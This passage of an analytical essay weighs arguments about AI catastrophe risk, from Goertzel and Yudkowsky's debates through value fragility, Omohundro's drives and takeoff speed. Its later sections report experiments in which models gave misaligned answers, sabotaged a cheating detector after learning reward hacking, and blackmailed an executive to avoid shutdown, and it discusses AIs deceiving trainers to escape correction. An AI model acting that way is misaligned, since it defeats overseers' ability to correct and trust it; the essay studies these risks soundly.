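He granted that the argument worked for anyone who accepted its premises. He found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible but agreed much less with the others. Human values seemed fairly robust to him, he could not estimate the odds of a hard takeoff, and he had no strong sense of how one would turn out if it started from an AGI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so.

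A commenter on LessWrong thought Goertzel had misdescribed the fragility premise. The commenter saw the main worry as programmers underestimating how hard it is to write down even roughly human values, and settling for something crude. The AI's goals would then be wrong from the beginning, whether or not they drifted later.

The premises about random minds and fragile values are mainly reasons to expect that an AI's goals will be wrong, rather than separate events. For the catastrophe to happen, an AI whose goals leave out what humans value must go through a hard takeoff that nobody can stop, and then end the human race. The table multiplies two sets of invented probabilities for these events.

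| | Unstoppable hard takeoff | Goals leave out human values | The AI ends the human race | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worried reader | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 36% |
| A doubtful reader | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5% |

A worried reader who thinks two of the three steps are very likely, and the other at least as likely as a coin toss, can still end up well short of "probably". Giving each step a 75% chance makes catastrophe only 42% likely. For catastrophe to be 90% likely, each step needs a probability of about 97%. A reader can therefore find each part of the argument convincing and still reject the claim that catastrophe is probable.

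Multiplying the separate probabilities of the steps is valid only if the steps are independent. If they aren't, each figure has to be the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. For example, an AI with bad goals might do limited harm while people can still switch it off, but far more after a hard takeoff.

A defender of the strong claim can reply that this is only one route to disaster. AIs might gain control gradually, as people hand over more decisions to them. Or, as one person in the LessWrong thread suggested, several AIs might be improving themselves at once, so that the one that spent the least time checking its successors would win. If the route in the table has a 36% chance and an unrelated route has 20%, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − 0.64 × 0.8, or about 49%. Ten unrelated routes at 10% each would give about 65%. Refuting the hard takeoff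 premise would then rule out only one of the routes.

The reply is fair, but it is easy to infer too much from it. The routes are probably not independent, because good safety research or a slow pace of development would make several of them less likely at once. Thinking of another route is also much easier than showing that it has a 10% chance, and one critic in the thread complained that the institute offered "disjunctive lines of reasoning" where he wanted evidence. Some routes also add little to the argument for a safety theory. Goertzel worried more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for massive destruction than about hard takeoffs. That would be a reason to fear AGI, but proving that an AI will keep the goals its makers gave it would not protect people from makers who want to do harm.

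### Whether anyone needs the strong claim in order to act

Goertzel imagined a reader asking what would happen if the Scary Idea were true after all. He answered that showing that a disaster is possible falls far short of "having an argument that it's likely". Some LessWrong readers objected that a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a large chance of a gain.

To do the calculation, one of them gave continued AI development a value of +1 if it went well and −1,000,000 if it ended humanity, and gave stopping to work on theory a value of zero. He supposed that the Scary Idea implied only a 1% chance of extinction, far less than Goertzel's "highly likely", and that Goertzel gave the idea only a 1% chance of being right. The overall chance of extinction would then be one in ten thousand, and the expected value of continuing would be about −99. With these values, stopping is better whenever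 the chance of extinction is above roughly one in a million.

The conclusion depends mostly on the invented figure of a million. The zero is doubtful too, because if Goertzel stops and a less careful builder carries on, stopping has not made anyone safe. Goertzel also pointed out that stopping would delay the benefits of AGI. He expected it to help cure diseases and greatly extend human life, and joked that people who put it off for speculative reasons were "killing my grandma".

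One commenter put the number of deaths in the world at 150,000 a day, which is about 55 million a year, or 0.8% of the 6.8 billion people then alive. Suppose, as the assumption most favourable to Goertzel, that AGI would prevent every one of those deaths from the day it arrived. Delaying it by a year would still save more of the people then alive, on average, than would die because of the delay, as long as it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Someone can believe this without accepting the strong claim that catastrophe is probable, provided they think that the risk is at least about 1% and that people would use the extra year well.

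Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a much smaller reduction in risk. In 2002, Bostrom thought that even a probability of around 1% would make existential risk worth very serious attention. His later paper *Existential Risk* builds on this with a rule he calls "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

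In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Phil Goetz compared Yudkowsky's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should be a Christian because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. He thought Yudkowsky was asking people to work on Friendly AI for the same reason, with the destruction of the universe in place of hell.

Nick Tarleton replied that Pascal's wager has two flaws and that Friendly AI has neither. First, Pascal gives no strong reason to consider Christianity much more probable than a religion in which only non-Christians are saved, so the infinite rewards on either side cancel out. Second, whoever promises the largest reward can exploit anyone who accepts the wager. Tarleton's first point is a good one, because people had specific reasons to think a carelessly designed AI more dangerous than a carefully designed one, even if those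 reasons were open to dispute. His second is less convincing, because a donor who gives to whichever group describes the worst disaster has the same weakness.

Tim Freeman, who joined the exchange later, did not think Tarleton had dealt with the underlying problem. He argued that anyone who allows infinite stakes in a calculation must consider, before eating an apple, whether Jehovah or Zeus would object. He preferred to limit how good or bad any outcome can be, so that a small enough probability stops mattering. That would protect people from Pascal's wager but would not let them dismiss a 1% risk. A participant in the 2010 discussion made much the same point, observing that things with a 1% chance happen quite often.

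Carl Shulman answered Goetz by comparing AI with other dangers, such as asteroids. Scientists can estimate fairly well how likely a large asteroid is to hit the Earth, and there are clear ways to spend money to reduce that risk. If the risk from AI were low enough, Shulman wrote, people could neglect it and work on those other risks. Goetz replied that asteroids weren't quite comparable, because an AI could spread through space and prevent interesting life from ever arising anywhere, though he also wondered why nobody was spending 10% of GDP on asteroids. Shulman's comparison still seems the better guide, because it makes the case for working on AI depend on how likely the disaster is and how much people can do about it, as well as how bad it would be.

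The same dispute had come up in climate economics. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that people who are unsure which probability distribution describes a danger have to average over many possible ones. The average can have a "fat tail", in which the probability of very bad outcomes falls slowly as the outcomes get worse. Suppose each disaster is half as likely as the one before it but does twice the damage. Every disaster then adds the same amount to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit. This is, roughly, Weitzman's "dismal theorem". Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't produce an answer here, and he concluded that society should spend more than it does on preventing the worst outcomes.

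A commenter brought the theorem into the LessWrong thread, along with an objection by the writer Jim Manzi. Manzi considered the theorem an elaborate version of the precautionary principle. He argued that if uncertainty alone were a reason to spend more, people who knew nothing should spend all their money on whatever they understood least. The commenter thought the same reasoning about AI would also justify panic about murderous aliens or killer vacuum cleaners.

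One critic replied that uncertainty was a "red herring". The critic argued that the result comes from adding up welfare across all future people, which makes even a small risk of extinction more important than large costs today. Anyone who doesn't want that conclusion can limit what the present should sacrifice for the future. Climate change would also have to compete for money with asteroid defence and arms control. Weitzman believed that surprise climate catastrophe was a greater danger than all other existential risks combined, but the critic did not find this plausible.

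Another participant asked whether anyone at the institute was arguing from uncertainty. He had understood its researchers to claim that they had good reasons to think Friendliness was hard. The commenter who had introduced Weitzman agreed that the institute seemed to be making the stronger claim that unfriendliness was very likely. She tentatively favoured research on human preferences, so that the theory would be ready when AI caught up, but saw less use in campaigning against everyone who did AI research.

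The cautionary claim is enough to justify paying a few people to study Friendliness, because that costs little and doesn't slow anyone else's work. Asking every builder to stop is harder to justify, because stopping would mean giving up large benefits, perhaps for decades. It requires either the strong claim or a very high value on future lives, and in either case some reason to think the builders would actually stop.

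### What experts estimated

Tim Tyler, a persistent critic in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, cited an informal 2008 survey that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had conducted at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median estimates were a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction before 2100 and a 19% chance of extinction from any cause. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, which may have pushed the figures up. By comparison, the British government's Stern Review of climate economics (2006) assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, or about 9.5% per century, in order to weigh future costs.

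*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reported a much larger survey, from late 2023, of researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median probability that future AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was again 5%. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave very high answers. When the question referred to human inability to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10%. Such a small change in wording doubled the median, so the figures are probably not very precise. They also predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

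Neither survey included a direct question about the strong claim, which concerns what happens if people build advanced AI without a safety theory. Respondents estimated the overall chance that AI would cause extinction, allowing for the possibility that nobody would build advanced AI or that somebody would solve Friendliness first. A respondent could consider extinction 90% likely if people built advanced AI without a theory and still answer 5%, but only by putting the chance of anyone doing so below about 6%. Few respondents can have thought it that unlikely, so the typical one almost certainly accepted a warning and rejected the strong claim. The answers show how unusual the institute's view was, but they are weak evidence of whether it was right, since most respondents had probably never examined the argument in detail.

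### How the strong claim had changed by 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the strong claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if any group builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely based on current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die.

Goertzel's version of the claim was about building AGI without a provably safe design, while Yudkowsky and Soares object to specific methods. Developers train large neural networks by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs improve, rather than writing in goals line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody understands the result well enough to know what goals such a system would have if it became far more capable. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about neural networks in 2006, when he could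 only guess which methods would lead to powerful AI, but by 2025 he could point to the ones companies were using.

The book's 2025 thesis is also about superintelligence, while Goertzel's wording was about advanced AGI. In his reconstruction, roughly human-level AGI was dangerous because a hard takeoff would probably follow. The book's thesis, as stated, applies to anyone who builds superintelligence, however long it takes.

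Yudkowsky and Soares now say that catastrophe "will" happen, a stronger claim than Goertzel's "highly likely". A prediction that confident needs either steps that are each nearly certain or many separate routes to the same outcome. They also call for an international halt, which Yudkowsky did not ask governments for in 2006. They do not rule out superintelligence built on a future science that people understand much better, but they want no one to keep building towards it with present methods until that science exists.

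## Whether an AI's values would be wrong by default

In the 2000s, the institute's writers argued mostly from general claims about minds and human values, not from the faults of particular training methods. Goertzel's premises about random minds and fragile values come from this part of the argument.

### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky (2006) asked readers to imagine a map of "mind design space", the set of all minds that could exist. A tiny circle in one corner holds all human beings, a slightly larger circle around it holds all biological life, and the rest of the map holds every other possible mind. He wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

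He thought people found this hard to take in because they deal only with human minds, which are very alike, and he gave an evolutionary reason for the similarity. Suppose an organ needs ten genes to work, and half the population carries each one. Only one person in 1,024 (2^10) will have all ten. Natural selection therefore can't build complicated machinery from genes that only some members of a species carry, and the machinery it does build ends up in nearly everybody. For example, people in every known culture feel joy, anger and disgust. An AI programmer isn't limited to designs that natural selection could build.

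His example of the resulting mistake is the old magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist never asked why an insect would find her attractive. A defender of the picture might say that advanced aliens would notice how much nicer soft skin is and re-engineer themselves to like it, but an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to make that change. A person who expects a clever AI to discover that kindness is better and adopt it makes the same kind of mistake.

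The example rests on the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, which Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky treated intelligence as the ability to steer events towards a target. A visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. The friend's skill explains why they reach their destination, but not why that destination is the airport rather than the beach. In a contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky connected the point with Hume's Law, the principle that facts about how things are can't by themselves settle how they ought to be. On this view, an AI could know everything about human suffering and still have no reason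 to reduce it.

Yudkowsky also made a counting argument in the blog post *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. At least two to the trillionth power possible minds could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, and a claim such as "every very intelligent mind is kind" is false if even one of them is an exception. The argument works equally well against the view that superintelligence guarantees kindness and the view that it guarantees hostility, and Yudkowsky himself concluded that people should stop generalizing about all possible minds. But a count of possible minds doesn't give the probability that engineers will build any one of them.

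The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that we can predict a good deal about how an AI will behave even if its goal could be almost anything, and that an AI with a harmless goal may not be harmless. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract it. Bostrom's paperclip AI illustrates how the drives arise. It has a reason to avoid being switched off, because the universe would then contain fewer paperclips. Like the car-painting AI, it also has a reason to protect its goal. It has reasons to acquire metal and energy and to become cleverer, since each would help it make more paperclips.

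An AI that wanted to prove theorems or cure diseases, rather than make paperclips, would have the same reasons to survive, keep its goal and acquire resources. Omohundro also expected such systems to behave more and more like the rational agents of economic theory, and to protect the internal measure they use to judge their own success. He did discuss exceptional systems that would want to change their goals.

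Omohundro's argument explains why indifference would be dangerous. A powerful AI that didn't care about people would still seek things that people need, and would have a reason to resist when they tried to correct it. But the argument is most convincing for a system that pursues one goal without limit over a long period. A translation program that handles one document and then stops would gain very little from continuing to run. Omohundro's definition of a drive also allows for designers to counteract it, so the strength of the argument depends on whether they know how.

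### Nobody draws a mind at random

Critics of the institute often replied that engineers build a product, look at what it does and change it until it does what they want, rather than picking a mind at random. Over the years software has become better at doing what its users mean, because users abandon software that doesn't. One argument was that it would be strange for this trend to reverse just as programs became clever enough to understand their instructions properly.

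Yudkowsky didn't think anyone would choose a mind at random either. He argued in the Edge piece that builders get what they programmed but not necessarily what they wanted. A deliberate design can still produce the wrong values, and if the right ones occupy a minute part of the space of possibilities, values that are nearly right may be no better than values that are far off.

He made the point about small targets with a Toyota Corolla. Of all the ways to arrange the atoms in a Corolla, only an infinitesimal fraction would give a working car, and someone assembling molecules at random would need many times the age of the universe to produce one. Yet Toyota has built tens of millions of Corollas. How often competent engineers fail depends on whether they know what they want, can test what they have made, and can fix it afterwards, so it can't be inferred from the odds of a random guess succeeding.

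Toyota has all three advantages. The argument about takeoff speed concerns the last two. Whether AI designers could say what they want depends on what human values are like, so the premise about random minds gives the argument little support without the premise about fragility.

### *Value is Fragile*

In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky wrote that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals and metamorals reliably and in detail. Metamorals are his term for the standards people use when they criticize and revise their morals. He said this conclusion relied on more of his blog posts than any other.

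His main example is boredom. He argues that an AI with nearly all human values except the dislike of doing the same thing over and over would look for the best experience it could have and then replay it forever.

Yudkowsky responds to the objection that any intelligent agent needs variety because it can't find the best option without trying others. He draws on a standard problem in AI, the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far. Suppose an AI can choose among 10,000 experiences and has time for a billion. It can try each one once in 0.001% of its time. If one trial is enough to judge an experience, the AI then knows which is best, and any further variety makes things worse by its own standards. Unlike people, who want some novelty even when they already know what they like best, this AI would want novelty only while it helped find the best experience.

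Yudkowsky gives two more cases. An AI might value the feelings people enjoy but not the events those feelings are about. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either. Or it might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, because its makers left out the value of conscious experience. He admits he doesn't know whether this last case is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value.

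Complexity and fragility are different properties, and the argument needs both. The entry *Complexity of value* on Arbital, an online reference work that Yudkowsky helped create, argues for complexity using the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that people value for their own sake. It argues that nobody could write the list as one page of computer code, because most of the items have no simple definition that separates the valuable forms from the worthless ones. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish fragility, because a complicated thing can survive the loss of a part, as an orchestra can still play a concert when one of its violinists is ill.

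Readers of the 2009 post pressed Yudkowsky on how rare human values are. He guessed that an intelligent species that had evolved elsewhere would very likely have something like pleasure and pain, might well have something like human boredom, and probably wouldn't have a sense of humour. He thought a paperclip maximizer might have something like pleasure and pain but was unlikely to have human-like boredom or a sense of humour. Some readers answered that an AI which had to do science and build spaceships would need to avoid repeating unproductive activities, so it would act bored often enough. That reply works only while the AI still has something to learn, and Yudkowsky was worried about what it would do afterwards.

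Robin Hanson had read the whole series and still rejected the conclusion. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values rather than others. Yudkowsky replied that people judge evolution's path by the values it gave them, so naturally the result looks fortunate. This is consistent, but it shows that "worth" in his thesis means worth by human standards. Someone who would be content with a future full of busy, inventive creatures unlike us would lose less than the thesis suggests. Yudkowsky would say that such a person is imagining creatures that are curious and free, and so is already assuming human values.

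Another reader saw that the argument depends on who is in control. A slightly wrong goal leads to a dull universe if one system pursues it relentlessly and unopposed. If many systems with different goals must compete and bargain, none of them can push its own goal to the extreme. Much of the fragility premise's force therefore depends on a hard takeoff, or some other event that puts a single AI in charge.

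The argument may also apply to people, since their values differ too. If any small difference in values ruins a future that is optimized hard enough, a future optimized for one person's values might be nearly worthless to everybody else. That may be true, and it's a good reason not to give anybody that much power. But it suggests that much of the danger lies in extreme optimization for any single set of values, human or not.

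Goertzel thought human value was robust because it has changed throughout history and already exists in many forms. He expected it to keep changing together with AGI.

The two men disagreed less on this point than they seemed to. Both accepted that values would change, and Yudkowsky wrote that he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose lives he couldn't understand, as long as their values had developed from ours. They disagreed about whether an AGI could easily become part of that development. When people pass their values to the next generation, the learners have human brains with the same emotional machinery as their teachers'.

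Goertzel thought an AGI could learn values in a similar way. He called human value "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", and thought people grasp it mostly through practice, empathy and remembered episodes, and very little through definitions. If so, a designer who tries to write it down will fail, and the best way to teach it to an AGI is to interact with it in real life. He admitted that such an upbringing wouldn't come with guarantees. It also leaves open whether a different kind of learner would draw the same lessons from the same experiences, a question Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard had already argued about for years.

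### Hibbard's happy machines

Hibbard proposed in 2001 that people should give intelligent machines emotions instead of laws, because he thought rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics were hopelessly ambiguous. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded the machine and human unhappiness punished it. Hibbard described the intended emotion as unconditional love for all humans. Yudkowsky quoted the two-stage plan at length when he and Hibbard argued on the SL4 list.

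In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky used the plan as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it did, a superintelligence that got its values from that network might cover the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, which are much easier to produce than happy people.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it involved an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person. He noted that video surveillance systems were already doing a good job of identifying individual people. Hibbard (2005) had made a similar complaint six months earlier in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*. He observed that the institute's own proposal relied on a machine that could recognize human screams, and asked why only the institute's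 machine would be able to read human emotions.

In his second reply, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a smiling human, but said the problem was how the AI would classify them. Pictures of the two are enough to tell them apart, but deciding whether both count as a "smile" requires a rule that the pictures don't contain.

The same training examples can fit many different concepts. With four pixels, each black or white, there are 16 possible images. A concept is any way of sorting all 16 into "yes" and "no", so there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible concepts. If a teacher labels eight of the images, 256 concepts still fit every label, and they differ in how they sort the other eight. In the blog post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky does the calculation for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. There are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536)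 possible concepts, too many for any feasible set of examples to single out one.

Suppose an AI is trained on smiles marked "yes" and on frowns, cats and boats marked "no". Both "a happy person's smile" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit these labels. Only the second concept includes a molecular smiley face, but the AI never saw one in training, so the labels don't rule that concept out. A learner therefore has to favour some concepts over others before it sees any examples, a tendency known as inductive bias.

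Yudkowsky liked to illustrate this with a story about the US Army. Researchers supposedly trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it correctly classified every photo they had held back for testing. It then failed for the Pentagon, because the tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if trained on the same photos. The story is probably unreliable. Yudkowsky wrote that it "might or might not be fact" and that he had never found an original source.

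The counting argument is correct, but it can't show that learning will fail in any particular case. It applies just as well to recognizing cats and handwritten digits, which programs learn to do because their inductive bias happens to suit the task. Yudkowsky expects trouble with happiness because the boundaries of such a concept depend on the rest of what we value. He mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whom doctors kept alive while her family fought in court over whether to stop. An AI trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece wouldn't learn what to do about her, because nobody there had faced the question.

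Hibbard's last answer was that people must agree very widely on how to classify things, because otherwise they couldn't understand each other. He told Yudkowsky that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". He had also given up hard-wiring. In his 2004 version, one set of learning processes keeps improving the machine's ability to recognize people and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree with the results. A second set learns how to act and is rewarded for the happiness that the first set recognizes.

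Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem. An AI whose reward was human agreement might manufacture tiny speakers that said "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard would reply that people wouldn't classify a speaker as a person, so the machine wouldn't either. That reply works only if the machine cares about the correct classification, not just the signal that usually comes with it, and Hibbard assumed that it would.

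Even a perfect classifier might not be enough. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposes that the AI has learned exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call a smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to be working. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles. A commenter thought this understated the problem, because an AI that counts smiles and understands its situation would know that it could produce far more later. Even while weak, it would therefore behave well mainly to deceive the programmers. If that is right, good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good values.

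### Whether a cleverer machine would be kinder

Goertzel had another reason to doubt that an AGI would be indifferent to people. He thought it possible that enough real-world intelligence tends to bring a sense of connection with the universe, which would discourage an AGI from crushing other conscious beings. He said he wasn't very certain of this or of its opposite.

In the LessWrong thread on Goertzel's essay, one commenter went much further and claimed that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy. An AGI that destroyed humanity for a quick gain would miss out on cooperation that might benefit it forever, he argued, and a mind that misses such opportunities isn't as intelligent as it could be. When someone asked how much empathy he had for an E. coli bacterium, he said none, because he couldn't cooperate with one. His answer weakened his argument, since a superintelligence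 might have as little to gain from cooperating with us as we do from cooperating with a bacterium.

Others mentioned psychopaths, who can succeed without empathy. He answered that psychopaths are neither intelligent enough nor long-lived enough to suffer the consequences of lacking it. With this answer, humans can't serve as evidence for or against the claim. He was also describing self-interested cooperation rather than empathy, and an AI that cooperates only because it benefits will stop when it no longer benefits.

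A more modest version of the argument came from a commenter who found it easy to believe that social animals need empathy to evolve high intelligence. But he saw no reason to expect those animals to feel empathy for creatures they had never lived with, and no reason in advance to expect it in an engineered machine. This seems about right. Intelligence and empathy may well go together in animals because of how animals evolved, but an AI's designers would have to reproduce the relevant part of that history or find another way to give it empathy.

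Trade gives an AI a reason for restraint even if it doesn't care about anyone. According to the theory of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 1,000 designs or inspect 100 bridges, while a human can produce one design or inspect one bridge. For each bridge the AI inspects, it could have produced ten designs in the same time. If it gives the human five designs to inspect a bridge, it ends up with five more than if it had done the inspection itself, and the human gets five designs for an hour that would otherwise have produced one.

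Vladimir Nesov replied that the theory compares trading with people to leaving them alone, but a superintelligence might have a third choice, which is to convert people and the things they live on into something more productive. Suppose the land and energy that keep the human alive could instead run a machine that inspects 100 bridges an hour. The machine would save the AI 1,000 designs an hour, whereas trading with the human saves it five. An indifferent AI will convert them unless the conversion itself uses a great deal of resources. Another commenter added that making a request to such slow thinkers and waiting for the answer might use more of the AI's resources than doing the job itself.

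Nesov's reply is correct but limited. Human societies mostly rule out the third choice by law and force, which is why economics textbooks can usually ignore it. The theory also doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on. But Nesov assumes that the AI is strong enough to take what it wants and doesn't care about the people it takes from. The trade argument still has some force for an AI that other AIs or governments could punish.

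### What language models know about human values

By 2023, language models had learned a great deal about human values without anyone writing those values down. Companies train these models first to predict vast amounts of human writing, and then to give answers that human raters prefer. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this counted against MIRI's earlier view. Barnett thought MIRI's writers had expected it to be very hard to obtain any usable function that sorted good outcomes from bad ones the way people do, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, came close to being one. GPT-4 could usually judge which outcomes were good in a described situation about as well as an ordinary person could, and it understood requests the way people meant them.

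His point was that GPT-4 made those judgements while it was still weak, and that anybody could consult them. He did not claim that aligning an AI was now easy, or that the institute had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. Yudkowsky had always allowed that a superintelligence would understand human values, but by then it might be too late to change its goals.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Barnett had misread the old argument, which was that human values are complicated and therefore hard to get into an AI's preferences. He said he had never thought it impossible for an AI to understand those values well enough to predict people, as a con man understands what his victims value.

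The 2006 exchange with Hibbard at least partly supports Yudkowsky's account of the history. Yudkowsky conceded then that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person, and he was already arguing about which classification would guide its actions. But *Magical Categories* also describes the real problem of Friendly AI as communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no training data can fully capture. Language models have made a large part of that task look much easier than it did in 2008. Their classifications agree with the human consensus, at least on ordinary cases, as Hibbard predicted a future AI's would.

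Someone might then use a language model's judgement as the goal of a more powerful AI. This is roughly Hibbard's two-part design with a far better recognizer, and it has the same weakness. The powerful AI would look for whatever the recognizer rates highest, including things it rates highly by mistake. Even a recognizer that judges nearly every ordinary case correctly can make mistakes in the strange cases a strong optimizer would seek out.

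### Experiments on misaligned models

Experiments from 2025 tested whether models that can describe good conduct will also behave well. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to coding requests with insecure code, without telling the user. All the examples concerned programming. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions on unrelated subjects. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

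The most informative part was a control in which the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it to use in a security class. The model trained on this version stayed almost entirely well behaved. Since the code was the same, the model trained on the original requests must have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code without warning the user.

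This result fits Yudkowsky's point about concepts. The training examples fitted both "write insecure code" and "be the sort of character who harms people", and the model partly learned the second, which nobody had intended. But the model had turned into a recognizable human villain, which doesn't look like a random draw from mind design space. It had evidently learned from human writing that different kinds of bad conduct go together. If they do, training a model towards good conduct in one area may improve its conduct in others.

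Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic found a similar effect with training closer to what companies do in practice. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, and then rewarded it for passing tests on which the cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

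Another Anthropic experiment bears on Omohundro's drives. Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Explicitly telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

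The researchers had built the scenario so that blackmail was nearly the only way for the model to avoid replacement, and they knew of no case of such blackmail in real use. Some models may have noticed that the situation was artificial. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in under 7% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often such models would blackmail someone in a real office, but they show that models which could explain why blackmail is wrong would sometimes use it to avoid a shutdown, although no one had given them survival as a goal. The models in all three studies are also older than the leading systems of autumn 2026.

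### Goertzel's answer in 2025

In his 2025 essay answering Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel still rejected the argument from random minds. He wrote that people are building AGI out of human knowledge and culture, not picking its values out of the space of all possible minds, and that they can raise it in contact with people. He also asserted the link between intelligence and empathy more firmly than in 2010, pointing out that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles or worms and tend to show more warmth. He doesn't regard language models as AGI, but he took the fact that training can influence their behaviour as a hint that machines can learn values.

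The comparison with mammals is weak evidence that intelligence brings warmth. Evolution may have given mammals warmth because they feed and protect their young, not because they are intelligent. Octopuses are also intelligent, but they mostly live alone.

Goertzel's point about where an AGI's values come from is much stronger. Language models learn from people, and even their failures look human, which the old idea of mind design space gave no reason to expect. Training does influence the models, as he says, but the experiments with insecure code and cheating show that it can influence them in directions the trainers didn't choose or foresee. Because the models were too weak to stop them, the researchers in both experiments were able to find the problem by testing the model and remove most of it by changing how they described the task.

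## Whether a fast takeoff would leave no chance to test and correct

The researchers who trained GPT-4o on insecure code found the damage by testing the model, and avoided most of it by describing the task differently. If builders can always find and correct wrong values in an early AGI, then wrong values are an ordinary engineering fault, like bad brakes. The arguments about random minds and fragile values would then show only that the first attempts will go badly.

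The strong claim, that a bad first attempt would lead to extinction, depends on nobody fixing the fault in time. The institute's writers argued that the AI might become too powerful to stop before anyone could react, or might hide the fault until it was that powerful. Either reason could work without the other, since an AI that became unstoppable over a weekend would have little need to hide its goals, and one that could hide them for years would have no need to gain power quickly.

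Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about speed for several weeks in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their posts. Hanson summarised the view he was attacking as one in which a stupid AI makes itself smarter, slowly and quietly at first, and then goes from well below human ability to well above it in less than a week. Nobody could predict its later goals from its earlier behaviour, and by then nobody could control it. Hanson agreed that in such a situation, if nobody could stop the other projects, the only reasonable strategy would be to try to be first with a friendly AI. He most doubted the speed, which was far greater than anything in past growth and left much less time than teams of people need to plan and react.

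### How self-improvement feeds on itself

Yudkowsky starts his explanation by distinguishing a thing that improves from the process that improves it. Natural selection produced the cat, whose anatomy is far more complicated than the rule "mutate, recombine, reproduce", but cats don't rewrite the rule. Scientists build on one another's discoveries, but with much the same brain as the first farmers. On his account, progress has sped up through history because each discovery opens the way to others, while the brains making the discoveries have hardly changed. An AI that could redesign itself would also change the mind that makes the discoveries.

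He compared the difference to that between spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it. Someone who puts $1,000 into bonds at 5% and spends the interest collects $50 a year, or $2,500 over fifty years. If they reinvest the interest instead, they have about $11,500 at the end. The gains in the first case grow in a straight line, y = mt. In the second, the rate of growth is proportional to the current amount, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential curve y = e^(mt).

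Not all self-improvement compounds like this. Yudkowsky himself gave the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If a programmer runs the compiler on its own code, it becomes faster but still applies the same optimizations, so a second pass improves little. For gains to continue, each improvement has to make the AI better at finding the next one.

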